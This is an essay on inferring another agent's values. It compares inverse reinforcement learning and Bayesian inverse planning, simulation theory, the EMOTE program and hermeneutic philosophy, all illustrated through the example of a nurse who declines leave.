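Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S)

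D is what the student desires, P is what he sees, and S is the actual situation. B₀ is his belief before looking, B₁ is his belief afterwards, and B stands for the pair. The last term is the prior, which now covers the student's initial beliefs and the situation as well as his desires. The other terms, from right to left, are the probabilities that he would see what he saw, revise his beliefs accordingly, and act as he did. For a whole walk, the program repeats the update at each step.

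In the first experiment, 16 people watched animations of the agent's walks and rated how much he wanted each truck and what he had initially expected to find in the far spot. In the second, participants knew the agent's order of preference among three food carts and had to work out from his path where the hidden carts were. If he looked at the north spot, walked to the west and then came back to the north, they concluded that his second choice was in the north and his favourite, closed for the day, was in the west.

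Baker and colleagues also tested three simpler models. One assumed that the agent's beliefs were always true, another assumed that walking took him no effort, and the third predicted people's judgements from the direction of movement without representing a mind. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average judgements, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is no correlation.

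| Model | Desires | Initial beliefs | Hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Beliefs always true | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Direction of movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

A model that can't represent false beliefs fails to predict what people say about beliefs. It also does worse on desires, because it can't explain why someone would walk towards a truck that isn't there. The movement model matched the full model on beliefs, but only after the researchers fitted ten separate weights to the ratings, and it did much worse on the other two tasks.

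The high figure for desires is less impressive than it looks because the full model was, in effect, only distinguishing between seven basic types of walk. Within a type, its predictions for individual walks had almost no relation to people's ratings of desire. Baker and colleagues also left out five of their 78 original walks because no rational agent would have taken them, so the results provide little evidence about how people interpret someone who acts foolishly.

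A larger limit is that the agent was a triangle on a screen with no desires, so nobody could check whether the participants' inferences were right. The experiments show that people reason about minds in roughly the way the model describes, but not how often such reasoning is correct about a real person. They also don't settle the dispute with simulation theorists. Baker and colleagues describe what people compute without claiming to know the mental steps, so a simulation theorist can reply that people infer desires by inverting their own planner.

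### Ana and the rumour

Suppose Ana believes a false rumour that her hospital ward will close next month. She badly wants a rest, but she expects to get one when the ward closes, so she declines paid leave now and saves it for later. An observer who assumes she knows the ward will stay open will take her refusal as a sign that she would rather work.

In the example of the trip with friends, what an observer infers about Ana's values depends on what he thinks she believes. Suppose that if she is devoted to her patients, she declines with probability 0.88, whether or not she believes the rumour that the ward will close. If she wants a rest, she declines with probability 0.12 if she thinks the ward will stay open and 0.88 if she thinks it will close. An observer who starts with even odds between devotion and wanting a rest, and ignores the rumour, becomes 88 per cent confident that she is devoted.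 If he instead gives her a 20 per cent chance of believing the rumour, his confidence rises only to 76 per cent. The probability that she believes the rumour also rises, from 20 to about 31 per cent, because believing it would help explain why she declined. If he were certain that she believed it, her refusal would not change his even odds between the two values.

If Ana later learns that the ward is staying open and applies for leave the same afternoon, she is acting like the student who turned back from the Lebanese truck. Her behaviour is now evidence of both what she wanted and what she had believed.

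Adding beliefs makes the inference more realistic but gives the observer more unknowns. If he had enough freedom to invent false beliefs for the agent, he could reconcile any choice with any desire. Baker and colleagues avoided this problem because they knew exactly what the agent could see from each square. Ana's observer would need to know which rumours had reached her and whom she trusts.

### Learned models and teams

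Baker and colleagues wrote their planner by hand. In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind instead trained a neural network to learn its own model of how agents behave. The network was trained on many simulated agents moving around small grid worlds, and it learned to predict what a new agent would do from a little of its past behaviour. It could also predict the mistakes of agents that had not seen an object move, as in the Sally-Anne test. The network was given no human values, but it mainly produced predictions, so an observer who wanted a statement of what an agent cared about would still have had to extract one. Researchers have since focused much of their attention on how language models score on similar tests.

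Inferring a person's values is also harder when that person is thinking about other people's minds. Ana may decline a week's leave because she believes that a colleague needs it more. Multi-agent IRL infers a reward function for each member of a group from their joint behaviour, and usually assumes that the members already know one another's goals. A version with theory of mind drops that assumption and starts with a list of possible reward profiles. It estimates, moment by moment, which profile each teammate seems to be following, then infers each agent's rewards while simulating the others according to those estimates. In a simulated two-player search and rescue, it recovered the agents' rewards even when they were working with strangers. Its success depended heavily on which profiles were on the initial list, so the designers had to know roughly what the agents might want beforehand.

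### Inferring values from other values

Even an observer who interpreted every one of Ana's choices correctly would learn only a small part of what she values, because her choices never involve most of it. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalization problem. He would hate to find a scorpion in his bedroom, for example, but he has never had the chance to show it by running away. Statistics about other people can fill some gaps, as when Spotify recommends a band that a listener has never heard. They help less with highly personal situations and not at all with events that have never happened.

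His solution is to infer values from other values. He is highly confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom either, because the cousin presumably values his health and a scorpion would threaten it. The reasoning also works in reverse. If Miriam gets a flu vaccination, an observer can infer that she values being vaccinated, and from this that she values not having flu.

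De Font-Reaulx expresses this in a formula. The value V of an outcome o is its intrinsic value r(o) plus the difference it makes to other outcomes x that the person cares about:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x|o) + V(¬x)P(¬x|o)] − [V(x)P(x|¬o) + V(¬x)P(¬x|¬o)]

The probabilities are the person's own, and ¬ means "not". Suppose Ana values good care for her patients at 10 and poor care at 0. She thinks they have a 90 per cent chance of good care if she works this week and a 60 per cent chance if she doesn't. The impact of working is then 9 − 6 = 3. If the work tires her and so has an intrinsic value of −1, working is worth 2 to her overall. If the hospital then books an experienced relief nurse and Ana thinks the patients will do equally well without her, the impact falls to 0, working is worth −1, and she should accept the leave. The observer can predict this without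 having seen her respond to a relief nurse.

De Font-Reaulx thinks that IRL researchers have missed this structure because they represent values on a single scale. Such a scale can show that Miriam values both the vaccination and being free of flu, but not that she values one because of the other. An IRL program might therefore infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. This criticism is strongest when the program's model of the world leaves out whether she later gets flu. If the model includes flu, there is still the familiar problem of distinguishing an action's immediate reward from the value of the states it leads to, and de Font-Reaulx's proposal offers a reason to favor the explanation based on the more basic value.

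### Where the observer's own views come in

The observer can do all this without caring about Ana's patients or Miriam's health, because the formula uses the target's own values and her beliefs about what leads to what. In practice, the observer seldom knows those beliefs, so he substitutes his own. If Miriam thought that the vaccine caused flu, the same wish to stay well would lead her to refuse it, and an observer who relied on his own medical knowledge would misjudge her. His mistake would be about her beliefs, and he could correct it by finding out what she had read or heard.

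He also has to guess which outcomes she values for their own sake. Macron's cousin might breed scorpions, in which case r(o) is high and the argument from health gives the wrong answer. Miriam might have been vaccinated to protect her grandmother, or because her employer required it. De Font-Reaulx's examples are convincing because most people fear scorpions and want to be well. An observer needs to know that, but he could know it as a fact about human beings without sharing the fear, just as Yudkowsky's paperclip agent could learn it from a survey.

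The formula also assumes that a person's values fit together, which they may not. Ana might keep refusing leave from habit, long after she stopped believing that her patients needed her. De Font-Reaulx cites a large body of neuroscientific evidence that the brain computes expected value, but that evidence concerns how people evaluate options in general. It doesn't guarantee that any one person has adjusted all her values to one another, and he has not tested how well an observer can use the formula to predict a person's values.

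The hardest links to fill in are conceptual, not causal. Ana says that she won't let her patients down. To work out whether she would tell a comforting lie to a dying patient, the observer needs the probability that such a lie lets the patient down. That depends on what she counts as letting someone down, which he can't learn from medical knowledge. De Font-Reaulx defines an outcome as a set of possible worlds, so someone has to decide which worlds belong in the set. If the observer decides by his own idea of what patients deserve, his values have entered the calculation, even though every later step is arithmetic.

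## Simulation: taking on another's aims in imagination

An observer who doesn't know what Ana counts as letting a patient down will probably ask himself what he would count as letting a patient down. Theory-theorists can treat this as a way to fill a gap in the data, but simulation theorists think it is how people normally understand one another.

The philosophers Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compare the two approaches to two ways of predicting how an aeroplane will behave in bad weather. An engineer can work it out from the aeroplane's specifications and the laws of aerodynamics, or she can build a model and test it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on simulation notes that someone who simulates another person doesn't have to build a model, because his own mind serves as one.

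Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each proposed a modern version of the theory in 1986, and Alvin Goldman soon became one of its most influential defenders. The three describe the process differently, and so differ on what the observer must share with the target.

### Goldman: pretend, decide, attribute

In Goldman's account, the observer creates pretend versions of the target's beliefs and desires and feeds them into his own decision-making, which runs off-line and produces a pretend decision. He then looks inward and recognises what kind of mental state he has produced, an ability Goldman thinks resembles perception, and attributes that state to the target. To predict what Ana will do, he imagines wanting her patients to be well looked after and believing that the ward is short of staff. He decides, in imagination, to stay at work, so he concludes that Ana will decline the leave.

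This takes him from a value to a choice. To infer a value, he has to work backwards, trying out pretend desires until one produces the refusal he saw.

He also has to keep his own desires out of the simulation, which simulation theorists call quarantine. Suppose he loves holidays. If that desire gets in, he will decide in imagination to take the leave, and he may conclude that someone is stopping Ana from going. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is an election in which the observer sees only one candidate as a reasonable choice. To understand an acquaintance who might vote for the other one, he has to suppress his own preferences and imagine having hers, using things she has said or even how she dresses and eats. This takes effort, so simulation theorists predict that people will often fail and attribute their own views to others.

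Goldman's observer imagines holding Ana's value without adopting it, and he doesn't need any goodwill to do so. A chess player simulates her opponent to beat him, and someone with psychopathy may be able to simulate a person to exploit them. But the observer does have to share Ana's way of making decisions. If she weighs risks in a way that his mind can't reproduce, he will get the wrong answer even with the right pretend desires.

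The evidence that imagination reuses ordinary mental processes is strongest for vision. Some patients with brain damage don't perceive the left half of the space in front of them and also leave out the left half of scenes they imagine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds little direct evidence of this kind for imagined beliefs, and philosophers still argue about what it is to imagine having a desire. Inferring values by simulation depends on imagined desires, so it relies on one of the less well-supported parts of the theory.

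### Gordon and Heal

Gordon thinks simulation doesn't require the introspection that Goldman describes. An observer who simulates Ana becomes her in imagination, as an actor becomes a character, and the word "I" in his thoughts then refers to her. To find out whether she believes the ward is short of staff, the observer asks, in her role, whether the ward is short of staff. He doesn't have to examine his own mind and attribute what he finds there to her.

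Gordon, in *Simulation, Predictive Coding, and the Shared World*, thinks that when people turn from planning their own actions to explaining someone else's, they keep their own beliefs and desires by default and change them when a prediction fails. Setting them all aside would lose useful information, since most people who step around a puddle do so for the same reason the observer would. But an observer who never changed any of them could not understand anyone who differed from him. People therefore start by projecting their own perspective onto the other person, then correct it repeatedly to try to take up the other person's perspective. Gordon compares this to video compression, which assumes that each frame will be the same as the one before and records only the differences.

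On this account, an observer starts by projecting his own desires onto the other person, and has to work to tell the two of them apart. His desire to stay dry guides his own walk, and he uses the same desire to explain someone else's. An IRL program can't start this way, because its designer gives it no desires of its own to project. Gordon accepts that projecting by default suits small groups of people who live alike. He writes that for people from a very different culture, it could be so far off that without extensive correction it would explain little of what they do.

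Heal limits simulation to rational connections between thoughts. If Ana wants her patients to be safe and believes that only a full rota will keep them safe, the observer can work out what follows by reasoning as she would. But if sleeping pills have made her too listless to fill in a leave form, he can't discover this by reasoning from her beliefs and desires, and needs to know what the pills do. On Heal's account, the observer therefore has to share Ana's standard of rationality, but he can entertain her values as premises without accepting them. Goldman regards simulation theory as a scientific hypothesis, while Heal thinks it is true a priori that simulation plays a large part in understanding people. Heal's view has roots in older accounts of how historians understand the past.

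### Cold, thirst and political opponents

If people judge others by starting from themselves, their own passing states should affect those judgments. Psychologists have tested this with cold and thirst. Van Boven and Loewenstein (2003), in *Social projection of transient drive states*, proposed that people judge how someone feels by first imagining themselves in that person's situation. A thirsty person will then tend to overestimate other people's thirst, and someone who has just had a drink will tend to underestimate it.

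O'Brien and Ellsworth (2012), in *More Than Skin Deep*, looked for limits to this effect. They ran one study with people waiting for a bus in winter in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and another with people who ate salty snacks without water. According to The Atlantic's *Study of the Day*, participants read about a person who gets lost on a winter hike with no food, water or extra clothes. The hiker was either a left-wing Democrat who supported gay rights or a Republican who supported traditional marriage. Cold participants overestimated how much the cold bothered other people, and thirsty participants did the same with thirst. In both studies, the effect disappeared when the other person's politics were opposed to the participant's own.

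The Association for Psychological Science's *Empathy Doesn't Extend Across the Political Aisle* suggests that people can look past a difference in gender or nationality, but a political opponent seems extremely different to them. The Jury Expert's *Polar Opposites* (2012) cites an earlier study by Ames in which the difference between people was smaller and the projected states were closer to values. College students projected their own preferences, such as a desire for body piercings or a view on capital punishment, onto other students at their university but not onto students at other universities.

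These results support simulation theory for targets whom the observer sees as similar. They are a problem for the view that simulation is also the main way to understand values one doesn't share, because participants seem to have stopped using themselves as a guide in just those cases. Gordon has a possible reply, since he thinks people learn to adjust their projections in advance, with ready-made templates for particular kinds of people. He allows that bias as well as evidence can shape these templates. A participant who reads that the hiker is a political opponent may therefore be simulating a stereotype.

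Participants did not necessarily become more accurate when they stopped projecting. The hiker was fictional, so nobody could check how thirsty he was, but Republicans and Democrats get equally cold in the snow. A participant shivering at a bus stop knew something relevant about being cold, and she seems to have disregarded it when the hiker's politics differed from hers. An observer who finds Ana's devotion alien could similarly overlook that she gets as tired as he does.

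The thirst results also conflict with a detail of Gordon's account. He thinks people don't generally project hunger, pain and other bodily sensations, perhaps because infants learn not to. But adults evidently do project thirst, and Ahn, Oettingen and Gollwitzer (2017) found in *Projection of visceral needs* that adults project it more when researchers make them thirsty and leave the thirst unsatisfied.

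Gordon gets better support from a brain-imaging study by Tamir and Mitchell, in which participants judged whether strangers would, for example, fear public speaking or enjoy winter sports. The more a participant thought a stranger's preference differed from her own, the more strongly her medial prefrontal cortex responded. That fits the idea that people start from themselves and do extra work to adjust for the difference. It would also fit a theory-theorist's view that the participant compares the stranger with herself only after making her judgement.

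One area of the brain, the left anterior insula, responds both when people smell something foul and when they watch a disgusted face. Huntington's disease damages the mechanism involved. People with the disease have difficulty feeling disgust and recognising it in faces, although they can still see faces normally and know what disgust is. They can still attribute disgust to someone using other visual evidence. Losing the feeling therefore removes one way of recognising it in others, but not every way. If values work similarly, an observer who couldn't care about patients might miss some signs of Ana's devotion but still infer it from her choices.

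### Which desires to pretend to have

An observer who simulates another agent seems to need to know that agent's values before he can begin. If he already knows that Ana is devoted to her patients, he can pretend to be devoted and predict what she will do, but he learns nothing new about her values. If he doesn't know, he needs some other way to decide which desires to pretend to have, most obviously a theory about people.

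Daniel Dennett raised a related doubt in 1987. If someone pretends to be a suspension bridge and wonders what he will do when the wind blows, he can draw only on what he knows about bridges. Dennett thought that pretending to have another person's beliefs was no different. Heal and Goldman replied that a person, unlike a bridge, is built much like the person he is simulating, so he can let his own mind work out what follows from a belief without knowing how it does so. This is a good answer about the process, but it doesn't explain where the pretend desires come from. Shaun Gallagher argues that people's motives are so diverse that the observer may learn from a simulation only how he himself would feel in Ana's situation.

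Gordon answers that the simulator starts with his own desires and changes them if they don't predict what Ana does. This is the inverse planning of Baker and colleagues, except that the observer runs his own planning process in reverse instead of a theory of planning.

So the observer doesn't need to know Ana's values in advance, and to that extent Gordon's reply succeeds. But the observer revises his guess only when it fails. Suppose he is a nurse who stays at work because he is devoted to his patients. He projects this motive onto Ana and predicts that she will decline the leave. She does, but because she dreads her empty flat. Since his prediction was correct, he has no reason to reconsider, and he can stay wrong about her motive for years. He might notice his mistake if she accepted a trip with friends. Until then, an IRL program that lists both motives would keep assigning them even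 odds. Starting from oneself helps when the target is similar, but it also works like a strong prior in favour of one's own values.

When a prediction fails, the observer can't tell from the failure which desire to change. He has to think of loneliness, for example, before he can pretend to be lonely. Gordon sensibly lets him draw on Ana's history, job, relationships and culture, but much of that is the general knowledge about people that theory-theorists say he was using all along. Many researchers now favour a mixture of simulation and theory, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia there is too little evidence to say how much each contributes.

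### Programs that model others on themselves

When an observer agent models a target agent on itself, its programmers have to decide where its pretend desires will come from. *EMOTE* (Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier solutions before proposing its own. Bussmann and colleagues (2019) applied the observer's values directly to the target. If such an observer valued days off, it would conclude that Ana was harming herself by declining them. Raileanu and colleagues (2018) trained the observer on all the possible goals, then used that training to infer which one the target was pursuing. This observer can understand a goal it isn't currently pursuing, but someone has to list the possible goals beforehand.

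EMOTE translates between the two agents' values. Senadeera and colleagues give the example of a woman who loves chocolate and dislikes liquorice. She sees a man enjoying liquorice and can't relate to his pleasure. If she imagines that he is eating chocolate, she can understand it and infer that he enjoys liquorice about as much as she enjoys chocolate.

The program first learns its own action values, Q_self, by ordinary reinforcement learning. It also watches a target that follows a fixed policy. A neural network called the imagination network takes each situation s that the target faces and turns it into an imagined situation s*, in which the observer's own best action would be the action a that the target took. A copy of the observer's value function then evaluates the imagined situation, and the program treats the result as the target's value:

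Q_target(s, a) ≈ Q_self(s*, a)

To get from these values to rewards, the program subtracts the discounted value of the best action in the next situation, s′:

R_target(s, a) = Q_target(s, a) − γ max Q_target(s′, a′)

Suppose the observer collects red pellets worth 10 each, the target collects blue ones, γ is 0.9 and moving carries no penalty. The network learns to treat the target's blue pellets as red. When the target is one step from its last pellet, the observer would value that step at 10, and nothing of value follows, so the inferred reward is 10. When the target is two steps away, the observer would value the next step at 9, so the inferred reward is 9 − (0.9 × 10) = 0. The program therefore infers that the target values the pellet and is indifferent to moving.

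Many imagined situations could lead the observer to take the same action, so training also penalises the network for changing the scene more than necessary:

Loss = (1 − δ) × error in predicting the target's action + δ × difference between s and s*

When δ is close to 1, the network barely changes the scene, and the target's inferred rewards are close to the observer's own, as in Bussmann and colleagues' approach. Lower values of δ let the network change it more. Senadeera and colleagues found that high values worked well. In one of their games, they set δ to 1 until the network could reproduce the original scenes, then let it make changes. This resembles Gordon's procedure of starting from oneself and correcting.

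### What the borrowed values add

EMOTE infers a single reward function where ordinary IRL leaves many possible. An agent that walks from A to B, for example, may like B or dislike A. EMOTE chooses between these explanations by finding an imagined scene in which the observer would walk the same way, then working out what the observer would gain there. It also sets a scale for the target's values, which choices alone can't reveal. Both results depend on what Senadeera and colleagues call analogousness, the assumption that for everything one agent values, the other values something to a similar degree. If a target cared ten times as much about its pellets, EMOTE would still score them on the observer's scale.

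Senadeera and colleagues tested the program in small grid worlds, adding the inferred rewards to the observer's own so that it would take the target's interests into account. In two of the games, either the target or one of its pellets was shut behind a door that only the observer could open. In the other two, the agents could harm each other. The table gives the percentage of games in which the observer opened the door or harmed the target. EMOTE has two figures because one version of the network changed the scene feature by feature and the other redrew it as a whole. The last column gives the results when the researchers wrote the translation by hand.

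| Game | Ignoring the target | Earlier IRL method | EMOTE | Translation by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target shut in: door opened | 44 | 99 | 99 and 83 | 100 |
| Target's pellet shut in: door opened | 9 | 17 | 40 and 38 | 19 |
| Both collect pellets: target harmed | 50 | 45 | 24 and 17 | 10 |
| Target only attacks: target harmed | 29 | 12 | 10 and 12 | 3 |

EMOTE did clearly better than the earlier method in the second and third games. In the fourth, where the observer wanted only pellets and the target wanted only to harm the observer, EMOTE harmed the target about as often as the earlier method but won more games. In another game, the observer was supposed to leave two targets' pellets alone. An observer that ignored the targets ate an average of 2.38 of one target's pellets and 1.66 of the other's. The feature-by-feature version of EMOTE reduced these averages to 1.88 and 1.25, but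 an older IRL method did almost as well, with 1.90 and 1.26.

The case for EMOTE therefore depends more on the rewards it inferred, which stayed similar when the layout of a game changed. But Senadeera and colleagues judged these rewards largely by how closely they resembled the observer's own, which is a fair test only if the two agents have analogous values.

One advantage of the method is that people can look at the imagined scenes to see how the program interpreted the target. The network usually recoloured the target's pellets to look like the observer's and turned the observer's own pellets into bare floor. In the games with harm, a button determined which agent could hurt the other. The network tended to reverse its setting, so that when the target could hurt the observer, the imagined scene showed the observer able to hurt the target. The scenes also exposed a mistake in the second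 door game, where the network sometimes imagined the button that opened the door as a pellet. The target had no use for the button, but it kept walking towards the door, and the button stood in front of it. An observer who sees Ana walk to the ward every morning could make the same mistake about why she goes there.

Senadeera and colleagues name two situations in which the method fails. In the first, the target has more varied goals than the observer, so the program's model of the target becomes too crude to be useful. Yudkowsky's paperclip agent, for instance, would have to imagine Ana's patients, her friends and her sleep all as paperclips. It might estimate how much she would give up for each, but it would lose what distinguishes caring for a patient from seeing a friend. In the second, the two agents' goals have no parallel, as when the observer collects objects and the target simply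 explores. The network can still find scenes in which the observer would make the same moves, and the program will still calculate a reward from them. Predicting the target's next step accurately therefore doesn't show that the translation is right. A better sign of a bad translation would be that the network had to change the scene almost beyond recognition.

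## Hermeneutics: understanding an agent from within

Hermeneutic writers want to know why declining the leave seemed right to Ana, and they don't think any number of correct predictions can explain that.

Max Weber, in *Definition of Sociology*, illustrates the difference with a man chopping wood. Anyone watching can see what he is doing. To understand why, an observer has to know whether the man is working for a wage, stocking up for his own fire, enjoying himself or working off a fit of rage. Weber calls this explanatory understanding, which means placing the act in a wider context where it makes sense. Without that context, he writes, even a perfectly regular pattern remains "an incomprehensible statistical probability". A colleague who knows only that Ana has refused leave five years in a row is in this position.

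### Re-experiencing and re-enactment

Wilhelm Dilthey thought that people can understand others' inner lives through their expressions, such as texts, artworks, actions and institutions. An interpreter works back from these to the experience that produced them, a process Dilthey called re-experiencing. He wrote that he, like most of his contemporaries, had little capacity for religious experience, but that by reading Martin Luther's letters and the records of the disputes and councils of the time, he could relive a religious struggle more intense than any a modern person could undergo. A reader can do this without coming to share Luther's faith.

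Many later writers took this to be a theory of empathy. *How is empathy related to understanding?* advises against that reading, partly because Dilthey seldom used the German word for empathy. His method relies on documents as much as on imagination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Friedrich Schleiermacher, an earlier founder of modern hermeneutics, likewise always combined imagining an author's perspective with other methods, such as studying the language of the author's time. An observer who followed either of them would read Ana's letters and handover notes before trying to imagine her state of mind.

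The English philosopher R. G. Collingwood was more interested in thought than in experience. In *The Idea of History* (1946), he describes a historian reading an edict in the Theodosian Code, a collection of Roman imperial laws. Besides translating the words, the historian has to see the situation as the emperor saw it, consider the alternatives and the reasons for each, and so go through the deliberation that led to the edict. Collingwood called this re-enactment. He thought it was possible because two people can think the same thought, even centuries apart, although they can't have the same sensation.

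Re-enacting the emperor's reasoning doesn't commit the historian to it. Collingwood held that a historian re-enacts a thought in the context of his own knowledge, criticising it and correcting any errors he finds. The historian may conclude that the edict was a blunder. Similarly, Ana might reason that she should stay because there are only two nurses on the night shift and the agency can't promise a third. An observer can follow every step of her reasoning and still think she should go.

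Re-enactment sounds much like simulation, but simulation theorists ask which mental process people use to understand one another, whereas Dilthey and Collingwood asked what justifies an interpretation.

### The rules that make an act what it is

In *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958), Peter Winch argued that an observer must know the rules of a practice to say what someone has done. A person who puts a cross on a slip of paper has voted only if there is an election and she has some idea of what elections are for. Similarly, Ana can decline leave only where employers offer it and people distinguish declining an offer from forgetting to reply, so a camera in her kitchen would record only that she left a form blank.

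The IRL calculation in Ana's case assumed this knowledge. It listed accepting and declining as her two possible actions, and whoever wrote that list had to know how hospitals handle leave. So even an observer who relies entirely on statistics starts from someone's understanding of the practice. But he doesn't have to approve of the practice, just as a factory owner who detests strikes can still tell whether his workers are on strike or out with the flu.

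Winch's medieval knight is a harder case. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports the objection that if understanding the knight meant thinking exactly as he did, it is unclear how someone from a very different culture could understand him. It concludes, more mildly, that an interpreter needs a lot of information about the knight's world before imagination helps, and even then may understand him only up to a point.

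### Parts, wholes and prior judgements

A reader interprets a sentence by assuming something about the whole book, then uses the sentence to revise that assumption. The philologist August Boeckh called this the hermeneutic circle in his 1809 lectures, according to Razeghi's *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026), which reviews hermeneutics for AI researchers.

Suppose Ana refuses leave every December, and the observer takes each refusal as further evidence of her devotion to her patients. He then learns that nurses without children work over Christmas so that the others can be at home, and in return get first choice of the summer weeks. Ana's December refusals now look like her side of a bargain. He also has to reconsider her refusal one year to give up a week in July, which he had put down to stubbornness.

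Bayes' rule shifts probability from one explanation to another but does not change the description of the evidence. Here the description did change, because the observer, who had recorded the act as refusing leave, saw that it was also keeping a bargain. A programmer could add the bargain to an IRL model, but only after someone had noticed it. But Bayes' rule specifies exactly how far a piece of evidence should change the observer's mind, and the hermeneutic circle has no such rule. An interpreter who is sure of his view of the whole can reinterpret every awkward detail to fit it.

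Hans-Georg Gadamer, in *Truth and Method* (1960), argued that every interpreter enters this circle with judgements he owes to his language, upbringing and place in history. These can mislead him, but Gadamer thought they also make understanding possible, since someone with no expectations about work or illness wouldn't know what to ask Ana. Her answers can then correct the interpreter's expectations, although Jürgen Habermas objected that a shared tradition may itself be distorted. Gadamer called the resulting understanding a fusion of horizons, where a horizon is everything a person can see from his historical position. The interpreter's view expands to include what Ana sees, but it remains his own.

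Gadamer also argued that applying a text to the present is part of understanding it, not a separate step that comes afterward. His model was the judge, who works out what a law means by deciding what it requires in a particular case. The Nightingale Pledge, which a committee in Detroit wrote for nurses in 1893, commits a nurse to devote herself to the welfare of those in her care. The words don't settle whether she breaks the pledge by taking a week off from a short-staffed ward. On Gadamer's account, a reader has to consider questions like this to understand the pledge, and today's reader considers them under present conditions, which include agency nurses and legal limits on working hours.

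The interpreter can do all this without becoming Ana or agreeing with her. Gadamer thought nobody can leave his own standpoint. He also accepted that once we know someone's standpoint, her ideas become intelligible to us whether or not we agree with them. But he thought an observer who stops there, like a doctor taking a patient's history, has withdrawn from the conversation, because he no longer considers whether what she says might be true. Gadamer's interpreter has to treat Ana's view as a possible challenge to his own. He may have to ask himself whether he takes his own work seriously enough, and he is free to decide that he does. This is more than simulation requires, but he still doesn't have to adopt her view.

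### Caesar and the cruel man

Other writers in this tradition say outright that understanding someone's values doesn't require adopting them. Weber wrote, "One need not have been Caesar in order to understand Caesar." He thought that imagining oneself in another person's place helps greatly in checking an interpretation but isn't essential to having one.

Max Scheler, in *The Nature of Sympathy* (1923), distinguished grasping a feeling from sympathising with it. A person can sensibly say that he can picture how someone feels but doesn't pity them. Historians and novelists need to be very good at grasping feelings, but they don't have to share the ones they describe. Scheler's most striking example is cruelty. A cruel man enjoys his victim's pain, so he has to be aware of it, whereas someone who didn't notice it could only be brutal.

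Scheler also thought that we can grasp a feeling without reproducing it. *I Feel You*, which defends his account against the charge of incoherence, describes empathy as a special kind of feeling that makes us directly aware of another person's emotion without our having it. If this is right, an observer could recognise Ana's dread of her empty flat without even the imagined dread that a simulation theorist would expect.

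Scheler's cruel man presumably hates being in pain himself, so he already has an aversion much like his victim's, but he lacks concern for the victim. The example therefore shows that someone can understand a person without sympathy, but not that he can understand a value when he has nothing like it. The Caesar example has a similar limit, since many people who have never commanded an army know what ambition is.

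Weber was more cautious about values that are foreign to the observer. The more radically someone's ultimate values differ from our own, he wrote, the harder it is to understand them by imagining that we hold them. Sometimes we can grasp them only intellectually, and sometimes we have to accept them as given and try to understand the actions that follow from them. One of his examples is extraordinary charitable zeal, as seen by people who don't feel drawn to it. An observer who doesn't feel drawn to Ana's devotion could take it as given that she puts her patients first, and work out her refusals from there. This is roughly what an IRL program does with an inferred reward function. On Weber's view, the observer would understand why she refuses leave but might not fully understand the devotion itself.

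### Whether empathy can justify an explanation

Hempel objected that empathy can suggest an explanation but not justify one. An observer who imagines himself in Ana's place may find that he would have stayed at work too. But this doesn't show that people like Ana, or people in her situation, generally do the same, and Hempel thought an explanation needs such a regularity.

Ana's case supports him. An observer can re-enact the reasoning of a devoted nurse, a lonely one and one who fears her manager. All three lines of thought end in a refusal and make sense from the inside, so the observer can't tell which was Ana's by checking which makes sense.

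Weber agreed that an interpretation, however clear, is only "a peculiarly plausible hypothesis" until someone checks it against events. He noted that people can hide their real motives even from themselves, and that similar-looking acts can have opposite motives. He recommended comparing cases that differ only in the motive in question. Where no such cases exist, the interpreter can only imagine the motive away and ask what the person would have done without it, a procedure Weber considered dangerous and uncertain.

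Winch rejected the idea that statistics could be the final test. He argued that the remedy for a wrong interpretation is a better interpretation. Ana's refusal of the trip with friends suggests that both men were partly right. It is evidence against loneliness that the observer couldn't have got by imagining her state of mind, but it counts as evidence only because he understands that a week with friends would relieve loneliness.

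Ana, unlike a Roman emperor, can also tell the observer that he has misunderstood her. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes this as one way to check interpretations of living people. But Weber's warning still applies, because Ana could be honest about her motives and still be mistaken about them.

William Dray, a follower of Collingwood, tried to answer Hempel. He argued that when we explain an action by the agent's reasons, we rely on principles about what a person should do in a given situation rather than regularities in what people do. But Hempel pointed out that such a principle explains at most why Ana should have stayed, not why she did.

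Karsten Stueber concedes this, and he also accepts that explanations in terms of beliefs and desires implicitly rely on generalisations. His defence of empathy is narrower. Suppose that Ana believes the ward is short of staff, and that nurses with this belief usually refuse leave. The generalisation doesn't show that the belief was her reason. The belief might have made her so anxious that she never opened the form. To be her reason, it has to fit with other things she thinks, such as that the agency won't send anyone and that her sister's visit can wait. She also has countless beliefs that have nothing to do with leave. Nobody has found a way to state in general which thoughts are relevant to a situation, a difficulty philosophers call the frame problem. Stueber concludes that an observer can pick out the relevant thoughts only by re-enacting Ana's thinking in his own mind.

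This argument depends on re-enactment being the only way to pick out the relevant considerations. Language models now do this in many everyday situations, although nobody has given them a general rule for relevance. Stueber could reply that they are doing something like re-enactment, but then re-enactment would no longer require a mind like Ana's. Even if he is right about human observers, re-enacting Ana's thoughts shows only that a belief could have been her reason. To find out whether it was, the observer still needs the kind of evidence that Hempel and Weber asked for.

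### What a perfect predictor would miss

An observer might predict every answer Ana gives to an offer of leave without knowing what nursing means to her. If his predictions also cover a closed ward, a trip with friends and a manager's assurance, he can tell devotion, loneliness and pressure apart as well as any interpreter could. If he could also predict everything she would ever say about her work, it would be hard to name a fact about her behaviour that he had missed.

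The hermeneutic reply is that the predictor would still not know how the facts fit together. Suppose that Ana's mother died in hospital, that a nurse sat with her through the last night, and that Ana has since seen nursing as keeping frightened people company. Someone who knows this can see why she refuses leave, goes to patients' funerals and resents paperwork, while the predictor knows these only as three separate facts.

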